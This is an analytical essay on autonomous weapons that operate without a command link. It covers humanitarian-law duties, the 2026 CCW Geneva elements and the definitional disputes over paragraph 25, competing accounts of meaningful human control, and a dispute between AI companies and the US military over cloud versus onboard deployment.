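# Autonomous weapons without a network link: human control, predictability and the international debate

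## The weapons, the law and the talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. The United Nations term is "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS), while opponents say "killer robot". Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it does, not its shape, and not every such weapon relies on artificial intelligence, as the Turkish news outlet Anews pointed out in a November 2026 explainer. Since 2014, states have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss whether these weapons need their own rules.

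Some weapons have a command link, a radio, satellite or cable connection that lets a person watch, direct or stop them after launch. An unnetworked weapon attacks without such a link or any other data from outside, either because its designers left the link out or because the link failed on the way to the target.

### One attack, from activation to impact

The Harpy is a flying munition that Israel Aerospace Industries builds to destroy air-defence radars. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, uses it as an example in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Before launch, designers and operators decide that active hostile radars are military objectives, assemble a library of the signals such radars emit, and set the confidence level required for a match. A crew can then launch the Harpy into a designated area even without intelligence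 on any radar's location. The munition circles and searches for emissions. It compares any signal it detects with the library and dives at the source if the match is confirmed. If the radar stops emitting, the munition breaks off.

At launch, the crew knows the area, the category of target and the standard for a match, but not whether the munition will find a radar, which one it will hit, or when and where. The crew also does not know whether the radar will be next to an empty field or a row of houses when the munition arrives. According to Sari's description, the signal matching does not take nearby houses into account.

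Sari's second example, the SPICE-250 made by the Israeli company Rafael, leaves more to the machine. Before the strike, its software learns what certain types of target look like, and in flight it compares this with the view from its optical seeker. The user sets a policy in advance for what the weapon may do about secondary targets. An outline in an image is only a proxy for the facts that make an object a lawful target. The weapon also has to track the object from detection to strike.

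### Who can still reach the weapon

The crew of a remotely piloted drone can make every decision about targets and force even when the drone is far away. Without a network link to the drone, nobody can order it to fire.

A supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can halt an engagement. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) describes this class. Armed forces use supervised modes to protect bases and vehicles from attacks that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The value of supervision depends on whether the supervisor has time to react and, for a distant weapon, whether the network link holds.

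Other weapons cannot be contacted after launch. They follow their stored instructions until the mission ends, and the people who launched them learn the result afterwards, if at all. A supervised weapon can become one of these if its link fails in flight.

A weapon is not autonomous just because its operators cannot reach it after launch. A "fire and forget" missile may be impossible to recall, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) classes it as semi-autonomous because a human operator selected the target. The hard case is a weapon that chooses the particular object it strikes when nobody can intervene after it starts searching.

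### What the law already requires

States agree that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons. Four of its duties come up throughout the debate.

Distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military objectives. Sari gives the example of a sensor that detects a vehicle. Mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets as a category, but a person or machine still has to establish that this vehicle is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm its planners expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. An attack on a radar may therefore be lawful in open country but unlawful in the courtyard of a crowded apartment block.

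The duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that had carried soldiers but returned to purely civilian use before the strike. An attacker relying on the earlier information would hit a protected object.

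Legal review comes earliest in a weapon's life. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For instance, a government buying a munition with image-recognition software would have to find out, before fielding it, whether the software confuses tractors with tanks. Some states, including Türkiye, have not joined the treaty. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the Geneva talks on 4 September 2026 that each state would conduct such reviews in line with its own obligations.

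*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the principle of distinction limits how, when and where armed forces may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. If that is right, the legality of a given strike depends heavily on the circumstances, and therefore on who knows about them and when.

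Lawyers disagree on this point. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements and cannot delegate them to a machine. Since an autonomous weapon picks its target after activation, people must make those judgements beforehand. In the ICRC's view, the attack therefore starts at activation, when the users must satisfy themselves that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it operates, will be lawful.

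Sari objects that the duty to verify attaches to the specific object under attack. When the weapon is activated, there is no specific object yet, so nobody can complete the verification. Taken literally, he argues, the ICRC's premise would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which is not what the ICRC proposes. The objection has force against a weapon that roams a large area for hours, but less against one that searches a small stretch of sea for a few minutes when only warships are there. Sari grants that an advance judgement could be realistic under the strict limits the ICRC wants.

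For the judgements that remain open after activation, Sari sees three possibilities:

- The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, along with what its sensors have picked up. Sari thinks this slows an attack so much that it defeats the purpose of the weapon.
- The weapon can make the judgement itself. For proportionality, which involves weighing lives against military advantage, most observers think this is beyond current systems.
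- The weapon can break off whenever a judgement comes up that it cannot make. This is the least demanding technically, but the weapon would then have to abstain even where only civilian property was at risk.

Only the first of these needs a command link. Without one, the people responsible have to rely on the machine's judgement or its abstention, and on any limits they set beforehand.

### The Convention and its consensus rule

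The CCW dates from 1980 and restricts conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be added to them. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

By early September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, 70 of them parties to the Convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but under the consensus rule that was not enough to open negotiations. But the major military powers have accepted any text that does pass, which is the usual argument for keeping the subject in Geneva.

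The detailed work falls to the Group of Governmental Experts. The name suggests a small panel, but every party may take part, and so may non-party states, international organisations and non-governmental groups. The Group makes recommendations and the parties decide what to do with them. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces most of its history:

- 2014 to 2016: The parties held three informal meetings of experts, one a year.
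- 2017: The Group, which the parties had set up the year before, met for the first time.
- 2019: The parties endorsed a set of guiding principles. Among them are that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.
- 2021: The Group failed to agree even on how to record its discussions.
- 2023: The parties gave the Group a new mandate, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".
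- 2024: The Group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a single draft for everyone to work on, the "rolling text".
- 4 September 2026: The Group adopted its set of elements by consensus.
- 16 to 20 November 2026: The Seventh Review Conference, a meeting of all the parties, gave the Group two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal nature open, as reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

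The phrase "without prejudging its nature" allowed governments that want a treaty and governments that want none to negotiate over the same text, because nobody had to concede in advance what the text would become.

### The 2026 elements and their earlier versions

The Group met formally for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. In den Bosch compiled the rolling text from states' proposals, introduced it at the second session of 2024 and then revised it repeatedly. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (2025) lists the text's five parts: a working characterization of the weapons, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility and accountability.

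The rolling text has several versions, which differ in important ways. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists those of 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025. The document page of UNODA, the UN disarmament office, has two later ones, of 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, followed by two drafts of the final report. The first draft, CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1, circulated on 7 July 2026, and the second, CRP.1/Rev.1, on 3 September. The final report is CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

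Sources give different dates for the agreement. On the last scheduled day, Friday 4 September, the Chair suspended the meeting and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a conference overrun while its last day formally continues. The talks ended in the early hours of Saturday 5 September. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP news agency report in The Express Tribune, therefore dates the agreement to Saturday, while the Chair dates it to Friday.

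Delegations changed the text considerably in that final week. The July draft required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC had urged states to keep that requirement. On 3 September Armenia still welcomed the revised draft's safeguards on reliability, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The adopted text contains none of the four terms. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that the text also lost its references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening it. In den Bosch's own summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is more favourable. He told a preparatory meeting that the measures are still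 based on a requirement that people can understand the use of these weapons and their anticipated effects in different circumstances.

The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains all five parts in full, and quotations from the draft come from it unless otherwise noted. Its clauses show what the Group had provisionally accepted by then. Because of the late changes, they may differ from what the Group adopted nine months later.

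The adopted elements are not binding. The Group recommended only that the Review Conference "consider and endorse" them, without prejudice to future discussions. France reminded delegations on 3 September that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one. The next day, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that the word "must" in the text refers to duties a state already has.

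So a state that attacks civilians with an autonomous weapon violates IHL, not the 2026 elements. The elements matter more where they go beyond restating existing rules, but the language there is softer. In the December 2025 version, states "should" limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and against which types of target. A government that ignored this would face criticism, and perhaps an awkward precedent in later negotiations, but it would not breach the text.

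That leaves much to the people who design and launch these weapons, including whether to give them a command link. With a link, someone could learn that the bus is back on its ordinary route and call off the strike, but an enemy can also try to jam the crew's signals or send false ones. Removing the link prevents that interference, but it also means no human can stop the weapon remotely after launch.

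## What it means for a weapon to be independent of a network

Autonomy and independence of a network are separate properties. A missile can fly to a fixed point without a link and without selecting a target, and a ship's gun can select its own targets with the crew a few metres away. People often confuse the two properties because a common reason to make weapons autonomous is to let them work without a network. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), autonomous weapons could let armed forces operate where an enemy has degraded or cut communications and traditional systems may fail.

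### Four connections

The command link can carry live video from the weapon and steering commands back to it, or as little as an abort command. An abort-only link lets a crew stop an attack, but because the weapon sends them no video, they need another way to learn that they should stop it.

A weapon with satellite navigation computes its position from the delays in timing signals that satellites broadcast. Its receiver sends nothing back, so the satellites' operators don't know that the weapon exists and can't redirect or stop it this way. A weapon can also navigate without satellites, using gyroscopes and accelerometers that track its movement from a known starting point, or a camera that compares the ground below with a stored map.

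Outside data and computing include anything else sent to the weapon's software during the attack, such as the new position of a ship that has moved or the output of an image-recognition program in a distant data centre. The sender may be a person or another machine.

Weapons linked to one another can pool their sensor data and divide targets among themselves without a person taking part.

A missile that navigates by satellite receives outside data, so it is not strictly unnetworked, but its crew may have no more control over it than over an artillery shell. Munitions that exchange data only with one another form a network, though anyone outside it may be unable to access it.

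The reason a connection is missing also matters. If the designers never fitted a command link, the crew know before launch that they won't be able to intervene afterwards, and they can choose the time and place accordingly. A crew may also switch a link off, typically because radio transmissions can give away a position. If the weapon's receiver stays on, a person can still send it commands while it transmits nothing. Jamming, which drowns the signal in noise, breaks the link against the crew's will. They may have launched the weapon expecting to be able to call it back, and they may not know whether their last command arrived.

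A weapon can lose one connection and keep another. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, a drone's video link may still work, and the pilot can then steer using the video.

### Sorting the hard cases

US officials considered existing weapon systems before they settled the Defense Department's definitions of autonomy, according to *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a US paper for the Geneva talks. Familiar weapons are still useful for distinguishing autonomy from independence from a network.

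| Weapon | Selects its own targets? | Reachable after launch? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine | Yes, crudely: it explodes when a passing ship fits its settings | Usually not | A weapon can pick its victim without AI or a network |
| Cruise missile with fixed coordinates | No: planners chose the place | Often not, though some models accept new orders in flight | A weapon beyond recall need not be autonomous |
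| Radar-hunting loitering munition such as the Harpy | Yes, among radars that match its library | Not when it works as a fire-and-forget weapon | Both properties can occur together |
| Ship defence gun | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes, from a console on board | An autonomous weapon can have a supervisor |
| Drone on a fibre-optic cable | No: a pilot does | Yes, through the cable | A command link need not use radio, so jammers may have nothing to jam |
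| Drone with onboard terminal guidance | No, if the pilot marked the target | Often not in the last seconds | Software can finish an attack that a person aimed |
| Networked swarm | Depends on its software | Depends on whether an operator has a way in | Links between weapons are not links to people |

*Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, offers a reason for the sea mine's "yes". A target profile is the set of conditions under which a system will apply force, and any system that independently identifies and strikes targets needs one. A mine's profile can be as crude as a certain disturbance in the magnetic field, while the Harpy's is a library of radar signals. In both cases, people decided beforehand what would count as a target, and a sensor reading then determines which ship or radar gets hit.

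Even when a weapon is said to select its own targets, people still do part of the selecting. In NATO's targeting cycle, as Sari describes it for the Lieber Institute, political guidance first settles which sets of targets the forces may consider. Staff then find candidates, study them, check the intelligence and confirm that each one is a lawful objective. Just before the attack, the crew confirm that the object in front of them is the one the staff approved. An autonomous weapon takes over only some of this work, chiefly the last step. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Sari (2026) therefore argues that definitions should depend more on how the operator and system divide the work than on which verbs they list.

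Terminal guidance is the case in which it is hardest for an outside observer to tell whether a person or the software chose the target. A pilot draws a box around a truck on the screen, and the drone's software tracks that truck during the final approach, when hills or buildings often block the radio signal. Here a person chose the truck, but with a different program the same camera and processor might search for trucks unaided, and the wreckage would look much the same.

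In a swarm, one drone may spot a vehicle and another may strike it using data its own sensors never collected. This makes the group more capable without giving any person more say in what it attacks. An operator who can reach even one drone might be able to stop them all, if the drones pass the order on and the relay survives.

### What the UN Panel reported about the Kargu-2

The best-known report of an unnetworked autonomous attack comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo on the country. In March 2021 the Panel described the fighting around Tripoli the year before, in which forces allied with the government there drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. According to the Panel, armed drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor munition from the Turkish company STM, then hunted down the retreating soldiers and their supply convoys.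 The Panel added that the autonomous weapons' programming let them attack without a data connection between operator and munition.

If that is right, the Kargu-2 belongs beside the Harpy in the table, with soldiers and trucks as its targets instead of radars. But the Panel did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 had selected its own target, attribute any particular death to one, or show whether the operators' links were working at the time. It mentioned the Kargu-2 together with ordinary armed drones and other loitering munitions, so its account does not show which weapon hit which target. It did establish that the munition had reached Libya despite the embargo.

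STM's chief executive later denied that the drone could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. How much control this gives the operator depends on whether they press it to confirm a particular target, such as a truck, or earlier, to start the drone's search for one.

The Kargu-2 is therefore poor evidence of what autonomous weapons have done in combat. But the events in Libya may not matter much to whether it is an autonomous weapon, because the 2026 elements classify a system by what it is able to do.

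### Paragraph 25 and the capability test

Paragraph 25 of the elements sets out which systems they cover, in an opening sentence and three subparagraphs. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that states had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons. The Chair, In den Bosch, preferred the more cautious term "working characterization", and subparagraph (c) allows it to be changed later.

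On 4 September, hours before the Group adopted its report, In den Bosch read his understandings of the paragraph into the United Nations record. He said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, so neither the designers' intended purpose nor the system's main function matters. The Group had considered proposals for a test based on intended purpose or main function and had not adopted them.

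China had made one of those proposals earlier in the week, asking for the text to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It was worried about systems that mainly mark targets or light up a battlefield but could hit and kill somebody in extreme circumstances. In den Bosch replied, according to the United Nations transcript, that armies often use weapons in ways their designers did not intend. His example was the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved a formidable anti-tank weapon.

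Subparagraph (a) covers what people decide in advance. Under its first sentence, a system stays within the characterization even if a person has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Under its second, a system falls outside the characterization if the personnel behind an attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS had a version of the first rule but nothing equivalent to the second.

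Delegations argued at length over the word order. Bangladesh feared that "specific group of targets" would let a system pick out individuals from a broad category. It preferred "group of specific targets", which would mean that a person had chosen every member. In den Bosch thought this would make "group" superfluous, and Mexico proposed dropping the word. The understanding that In den Bosch recorded on 4 September keeps "specific group of targets" but addresses much of Bangladesh's concern. Under it, the personnel themselves must have determined the group, such as a particular formation, so a category within which the system works out what to attack does not qualify.

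If a scout sees six tanks cross a bridge and the crew send a munition after those six, they have chosen a specific group. "Tanks in this valley" and "hostile radars in this area" are categories, not specific groups. Paragraph 25 therefore covers the Harpy, and under subparagraph (b) it does so even when the Harpy destroys a radar and kills nobody.

The sea mine is harder to classify. Nobody chooses the particular ship that sets it off, which suggests that the Chair's understanding includes it. It could be excluded on the grounds that a simple fuse does not "identify" anything, but states have never agreed what that verb means. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that some states at the Geneva talks take it to mean recognising an object that matches a profile, while others take it to mean developing the profile itself. The ICRC warned that the second meaning would exclude every weapon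 that cannot set its own profile. That would also exclude the Harpy, because people stock its library.

#### The gap between choosing and striking

Even a well-chosen target can change after launch. Ireland argued that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. Pakistan was concerned about a system that, once released against a set of targets, determines on its own when to strike over a long period. To address dormant systems, the Chair tried out a draft under which a system would fall outside the characterization only if personnel also determined "the moment of engagement".

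The United Kingdom objected that nobody fixes the exact moment when a mine, a loitering munition or a precision-guided weapon meets its target. Singapore made the same point about missiles and torpedoes. Türkiye complained that the addition would cover fire-and-forget systems even when a human had designated the target. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, which Brazil, France and Ukraine preferred. South Korea doubted that anyone could determine the precise circumstances on a moving battlefield and wanted to add "anticipated" or "general".

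Britain and the states that agreed with it were right that exact timing is a poor test of autonomy. A torpedo that takes four minutes to reach a ship is not autonomous merely because the crew could not predict the second of impact. But Ireland's concern still applies after the change of wording, and it is most serious for unnetworked weapons, because they rely on the earlier assessment until they reach the target.

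### A piloted drone that selects targets only when its link fails

In one hypothetical case, a pilot flies a drone by radio above a road. While the link works, the pilot picks every target and gives every order to fire. If the link stays down for a minute, the drone's software searches for armoured vehicles inside an area the crew marked before take-off, and the drone attacks the first match.

On the Chair's reading, paragraph 25 covers this drone because it can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, even though the crew hope never to use this fallback. The drone is still covered if the crew drew the search area and approved the profile, because together these define only a category of target. A test of primary function would probably have excluded the drone, since its main job is to follow the pilot's orders.

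The drone's status is less clear in ordinary use, when the link works. In den Bosch's statement covered any system with the relevant capability, but the exclusion in subparagraph (a) depends on what the personnel do in the attack. If the pilot picks out one tank and destroys it, a person has determined the specific target, and the second sentence seems to exclude the drone. On a literal reading, the drone would then fall outside the characterization each time the pilot chose a target and within it again when the link failed.

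That would be a strange result for duties that arise before any attack. Engineers have to test the fallback before take-off, when nobody knows whether the drone will use it. A more workable reading would treat the drone as covered throughout for testing, training and legal review, and apply the exclusion only to individual attacks in which the pilot chose the target. The Chair's understandings are compatible with that reading but do not require it.

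Czechia instead suggested looking at what people and machines each do in a particular operational context, because it wanted to avoid automatically including air defences and similar systems that must react within seconds. By that standard, the drone would probably not count until its link failed.

Small changes to the fallback also change the answer. A drone that flies home when the link drops cannot select a target, so the paragraph does not apply to it. If the pilot has already marked a particular convoy and the drone goes on to attack those trucks after losing the link, the pilot chose the group and the exclusion applies, at least while the trucks stay together. If they scatter into other traffic, the software has to work out which trucks belonged to the convoy, which starts to look like selection again.

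An outsider would struggle to check any of this, because a software update could add or remove the fallback overnight without any physical change to the aircraft. This is a weakness of a capability test, although a test of the designers' intentions would be no easier to check.

The answer matters less than the drafting disputes might suggest, because the elements do not prohibit every system they cover and, as France pointed out during the debate, a system outside the characterization must still comply with IHL.

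### Cloud and onboard computing in the Pentagon contracts

The software that selects a target can run outside the weapon. A drone could send its video to a data centre, where a program picks a target and sends back an order to strike. The June 2026 draft of paragraph 25 referred to "functionally integrated" components, and Mexico wanted to keep the phrase because a system need not be in one piece. When the Chair proposed "operate together" instead, Brazil was satisfied that this still covered systems spread over more than one physical space, and Pakistan accepted the change on the same understanding. Bangladesh, however, feared uncertainty about networked systems whose parts perform different functions. Australia did not think the text was meant to cover software that only supplies information to an autonomous weapon.

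The location of the software also became an issue between AI companies and the US military in early 2026. Anthropic prohibited the use of its AI model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The US Department of War pressed the company to change those terms. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, recounts what followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary oversight did not yet exist. The government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and a few hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement.

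OpenAI defended its agreement partly on technical grounds. It said in a public statement that its models would run only in the cloud, on remote servers alongside safety systems that OpenAI operates. It would not put the models on "edge" devices, meaning computers in or near the equipment they serve, where somebody might use the models for autonomous weapons. The Atlantic reported that Anthropic doubted the distinction mattered much, because military networks can connect drones in the field to distant data centres.

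OpenAI's argument has some merit. A munition that relies on a remote model loses the model's help as soon as an enemy jams the connection. A cloud-only rule therefore keeps the model itself out of unnetworked weapons. It also lets the company monitor how the military uses the model and, if the contract permits, cut off access. Once a copy runs on a drone's own processor, the company has little control over it.

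But where the software runs does not determine who selects the target. In the data-centre example, the model runs in the cloud over a working link, and no human takes part in the decision. In the example of the pilot who drew a box around a truck, a person chose the target, even though the software was on board and the radio may have been dead. Knowing where the software runs helps establish who can switch it off, but is much less useful for establishing who controls the weapon. Amodei's two objections, about reliability and oversight, apply wherever the model runs.

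A cloud-only rule also leaves a gap, because a model's output can be used after the connection ends. Staff could use a remote model to draw up a list of targets or a target profile, load the result onto a munition and launch it with no link. The output would guide the attack even though the model never left the data centre.

The contract's alleged wording, which Varella cites, addresses control more directly. It bars the military from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. How much this forbids depends on those rules, and the Department writes its own policy. At the Geneva talks that March, the US delegation would not accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

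## Meaningful human control and whether it needs a live link

The American objection to the words "human control" is part of a dispute that began in 2013. That year Richard Moyes, of the British campaign group Article 36, urged the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons and put "meaningful human control over individual attacks" at the centre of his proposal. By May 2014, when states first discussed the weapons in Geneva, the phrase was a major theme, though nobody had settled what it meant. A weapon without a network link can be under human control only if decisions made before launch can count as control, because nobody can step in afterwards.

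### What different authors require

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists three requirements from a paper by Article 36. The people planning and launching an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing an object as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. None of these requires that a person be able to stop a weapon after launch.

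In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want limits on military robots, set out minimum standards for meaningful human control. The commander had to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and be able to react to anything that had changed since the planning. The commander also had to take an active part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate, and have a means of suspending or aborting it rapidly. A weapon without a link fails at least the last of these requirements.

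Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, started instead from the way armed forces already use weapons. They arrived at three components:

1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have sufficient information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
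3. Designers build and test the weapon, and armed forces train its operators, so as to ensure effective control over its use.

Under this definition, a fire-and-forget weapon can be under meaningful human control, because a trained operator knows how it will function in a given environment and what its limitations are. Horowitz and Scharre left open whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or just describes what it takes to comply with existing ones. If it is a new requirement, a weapon could satisfy every existing rule of IHL and still be illegal because it lacks meaningful human control.

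In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract test with two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, which include plain facts, such as that an object is a tank. Under the "tracing" condition, it must be possible to trace what the system does to a proper moral understanding held by at least one relevant person. According to Wood (2026), who disagrees with them, they concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because the weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to the morally relevant features of their surroundings. Neither condition mentions a link, but a link is an obvious way to meet the first, because a pilot who sees children running towards the truck can respond to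 them when the software cannot.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whom Wood cites among the writers who tie control to context, gave up the search for a single standard. They distinguish five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
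4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets on the basis of goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are their default. States could agree on exceptions based on what a weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, level 4 might be enough for a ship's defences against incoming missiles. Both the default and the exceptions are meant to keep a person able to prevent a malfunction from killing civilians, to bear criminal responsibility if the attack is a crime, and to make the decision when lives are at stake.

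An unnetworked autonomous weapon operates at level 5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider incompatible with meaningful human control. They make one exception, for a weapon confined so tightly in space and time that its targeting decisions can be reliably traced to people. They also place a salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks at level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a person chose the line.

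### The argument from intervention

ICRAC's demand for a means of aborting leads to a short argument against every unnetworked weapon:

1. An attack is under meaningful human control only if a person can intervene until it takes effect.
2. Nobody can intervene in the attack of an unnetworked weapon after launch.
3. So the attacks of unnetworked weapons are not under meaningful human control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is true more or less by definition. An army could try to shoot down its own drone, but hardly anyone would call that control. The argument therefore depends on whether the first premise is true.

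Artillery is a counterexample to the claim that human control requires a live link. Once the gun has fired, nobody can call the shell back, yet few people would say that artillery is outside human control. Horowitz and Scharre make the same point about catapults and slings. Only modern guided weapons let commanders redirect or abort a projectile in flight, so most weapons in history would fail a standard that required this, and the standard would miss whatever is new about autonomy.

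A good reply is that the gun crew settle the shell's target when they fire, and the shell will not look for another one. An autonomous weapon's target is still undecided when the crew launch it. The first premise can be revised to account for this difference: an attack is under meaningful human control only if, for each thing the weapon strikes, a person either chose that thing before launch or can still intervene. The shell and a missile locked onto a particular tank meet this condition, but the Harpy does not.

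The amended premise is much better, but it overstates how far a gun crew choose what their shell hits. They choose a place, and what is in that place can change. A shell fired at a crossroads twenty kilometres away takes about a minute to arrive, and a bus that nobody chose as a target can arrive in the same minute. If the attack was still under control, this is probably because the crew's knowledge of the crossroads was only a minute old when the shell landed.

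Wood adds more cases that the amended premise would have to exclude. An anti-tank mine strikes a vehicle that nobody picked out. Active protection systems on armoured vehicles shoot down incoming rockets, often without anyone able to approve or stop the shot. A defender of the premise could accept the result for mines, and might point out that most states have banned anti-personnel mines after armies had considered them normal for decades. That result is harder to accept for active protection systems, which destroy rockets.

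A more defensible premise is that a person must either be able to intervene or have good grounds at launch for a judgement that will still hold at the moment of the strike, whichever permitted target the weapon hits. On that premise, the missing link does not by itself settle whether a person has meaningful control. The answer also depends on how long the weapon will search, where, and for what.

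### Wood's case for limits set beforehand

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, goes further and argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon they cannot contact at all. In one of his examples, someone who sets an office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit controls the temperature, though the device does the heating and has no information about the reasons for the setting. He thinks this is still true of a "smart" thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels, even if the owner can change the setting only early in the morning. If a colleague with a medical condition then visits and finds the room too cold, the owner has been forgetful but has not lost control of the thermostat.

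Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules the weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. A responsible crew would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still operating. They could also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or load a list of markings that identify objects it must never strike. Each of these restrictions rules out some outcomes and leaves those closer to what the crew intended. Wood calls such a system "will-extending".

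He adds the condition that users must understand the system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, which rules out weapons that keep learning in the field. He also assumes that states act in good faith, arguing that no rule about control would matter to a state that doesn't.

I think Wood is right that control does not have to be simultaneous with the attack, and the example of the shell is enough to support this.

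Wood's account of what counts as control is more doubtful. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the weapon and is merely exercising it criminally. He says the same of a crew who send the anti-tank weapon out knowing that it might hit a bulldozer. If so, control is compatible with gross recklessness, and a government that promised to keep its weapons under meaningful human control would be promising very little. Wood can answer that other rules forbid recklessness and that control was only meant as a minimum. But Moyes and ICRAC wanted control over *attacks*, and a person can control a gun without controlling where its bullets land.

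Amoroso and Tamburrini focus instead on what the commander knows. Like Ireland in Geneva, they stress that an assessment made before launch goes out of date. If the weapon kills civilians because the battlefield has changed, the commander can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen it, and the prosecutor may find no one with the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires. The thermostat analogy is a poor guide here because civilian deaths, unlike a cold room, can't be reversed.

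At least one air force has found limits set beforehand inadequate for a particular war. The early version of Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, searched a designated area for targets by itself. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version with laser guidance, which let a person select the target. The case is consistent with Wood's position, since Wood would expect a crew to adapt to the setting, but it suggests that in some settings the only adequate adaptation is to have a person choose the target.

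### How limits reduce what can go wrong

A crew can limit which types of target a weapon may attack, where and for how long it operates, and how many attacks it may make. Some of these limits are physical. As Wood notes, a weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a large building. Other limits are set in software, such as a timer that deactivates the weapon an hour after launch.

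A limit on target type determines which objects can trigger an attack, and limits on area and time determine how many objects the weapon will encounter. If *n* civilian vehicles pass the sensor and the software mistakes each one for a target with probability *p*, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose that 200 lorries and tractors use a road each day and the software misidentifies one in a thousand. If the weapon is active for ten minutes, one or two vehicles pass and the chance of a mistaken attack is about 0.14 per cent. If it is active for three days, 600 pass and the chance rises to about 45 per cent at the same error rate.

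These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that errors are independent. Real errors probably are not, because software that misreads one model of tractor is likely to misread that model every time. The limit on the number of attacks helps here, because a weapon with one warhead cannot repeat the mistake the way a weapon with twelve can.

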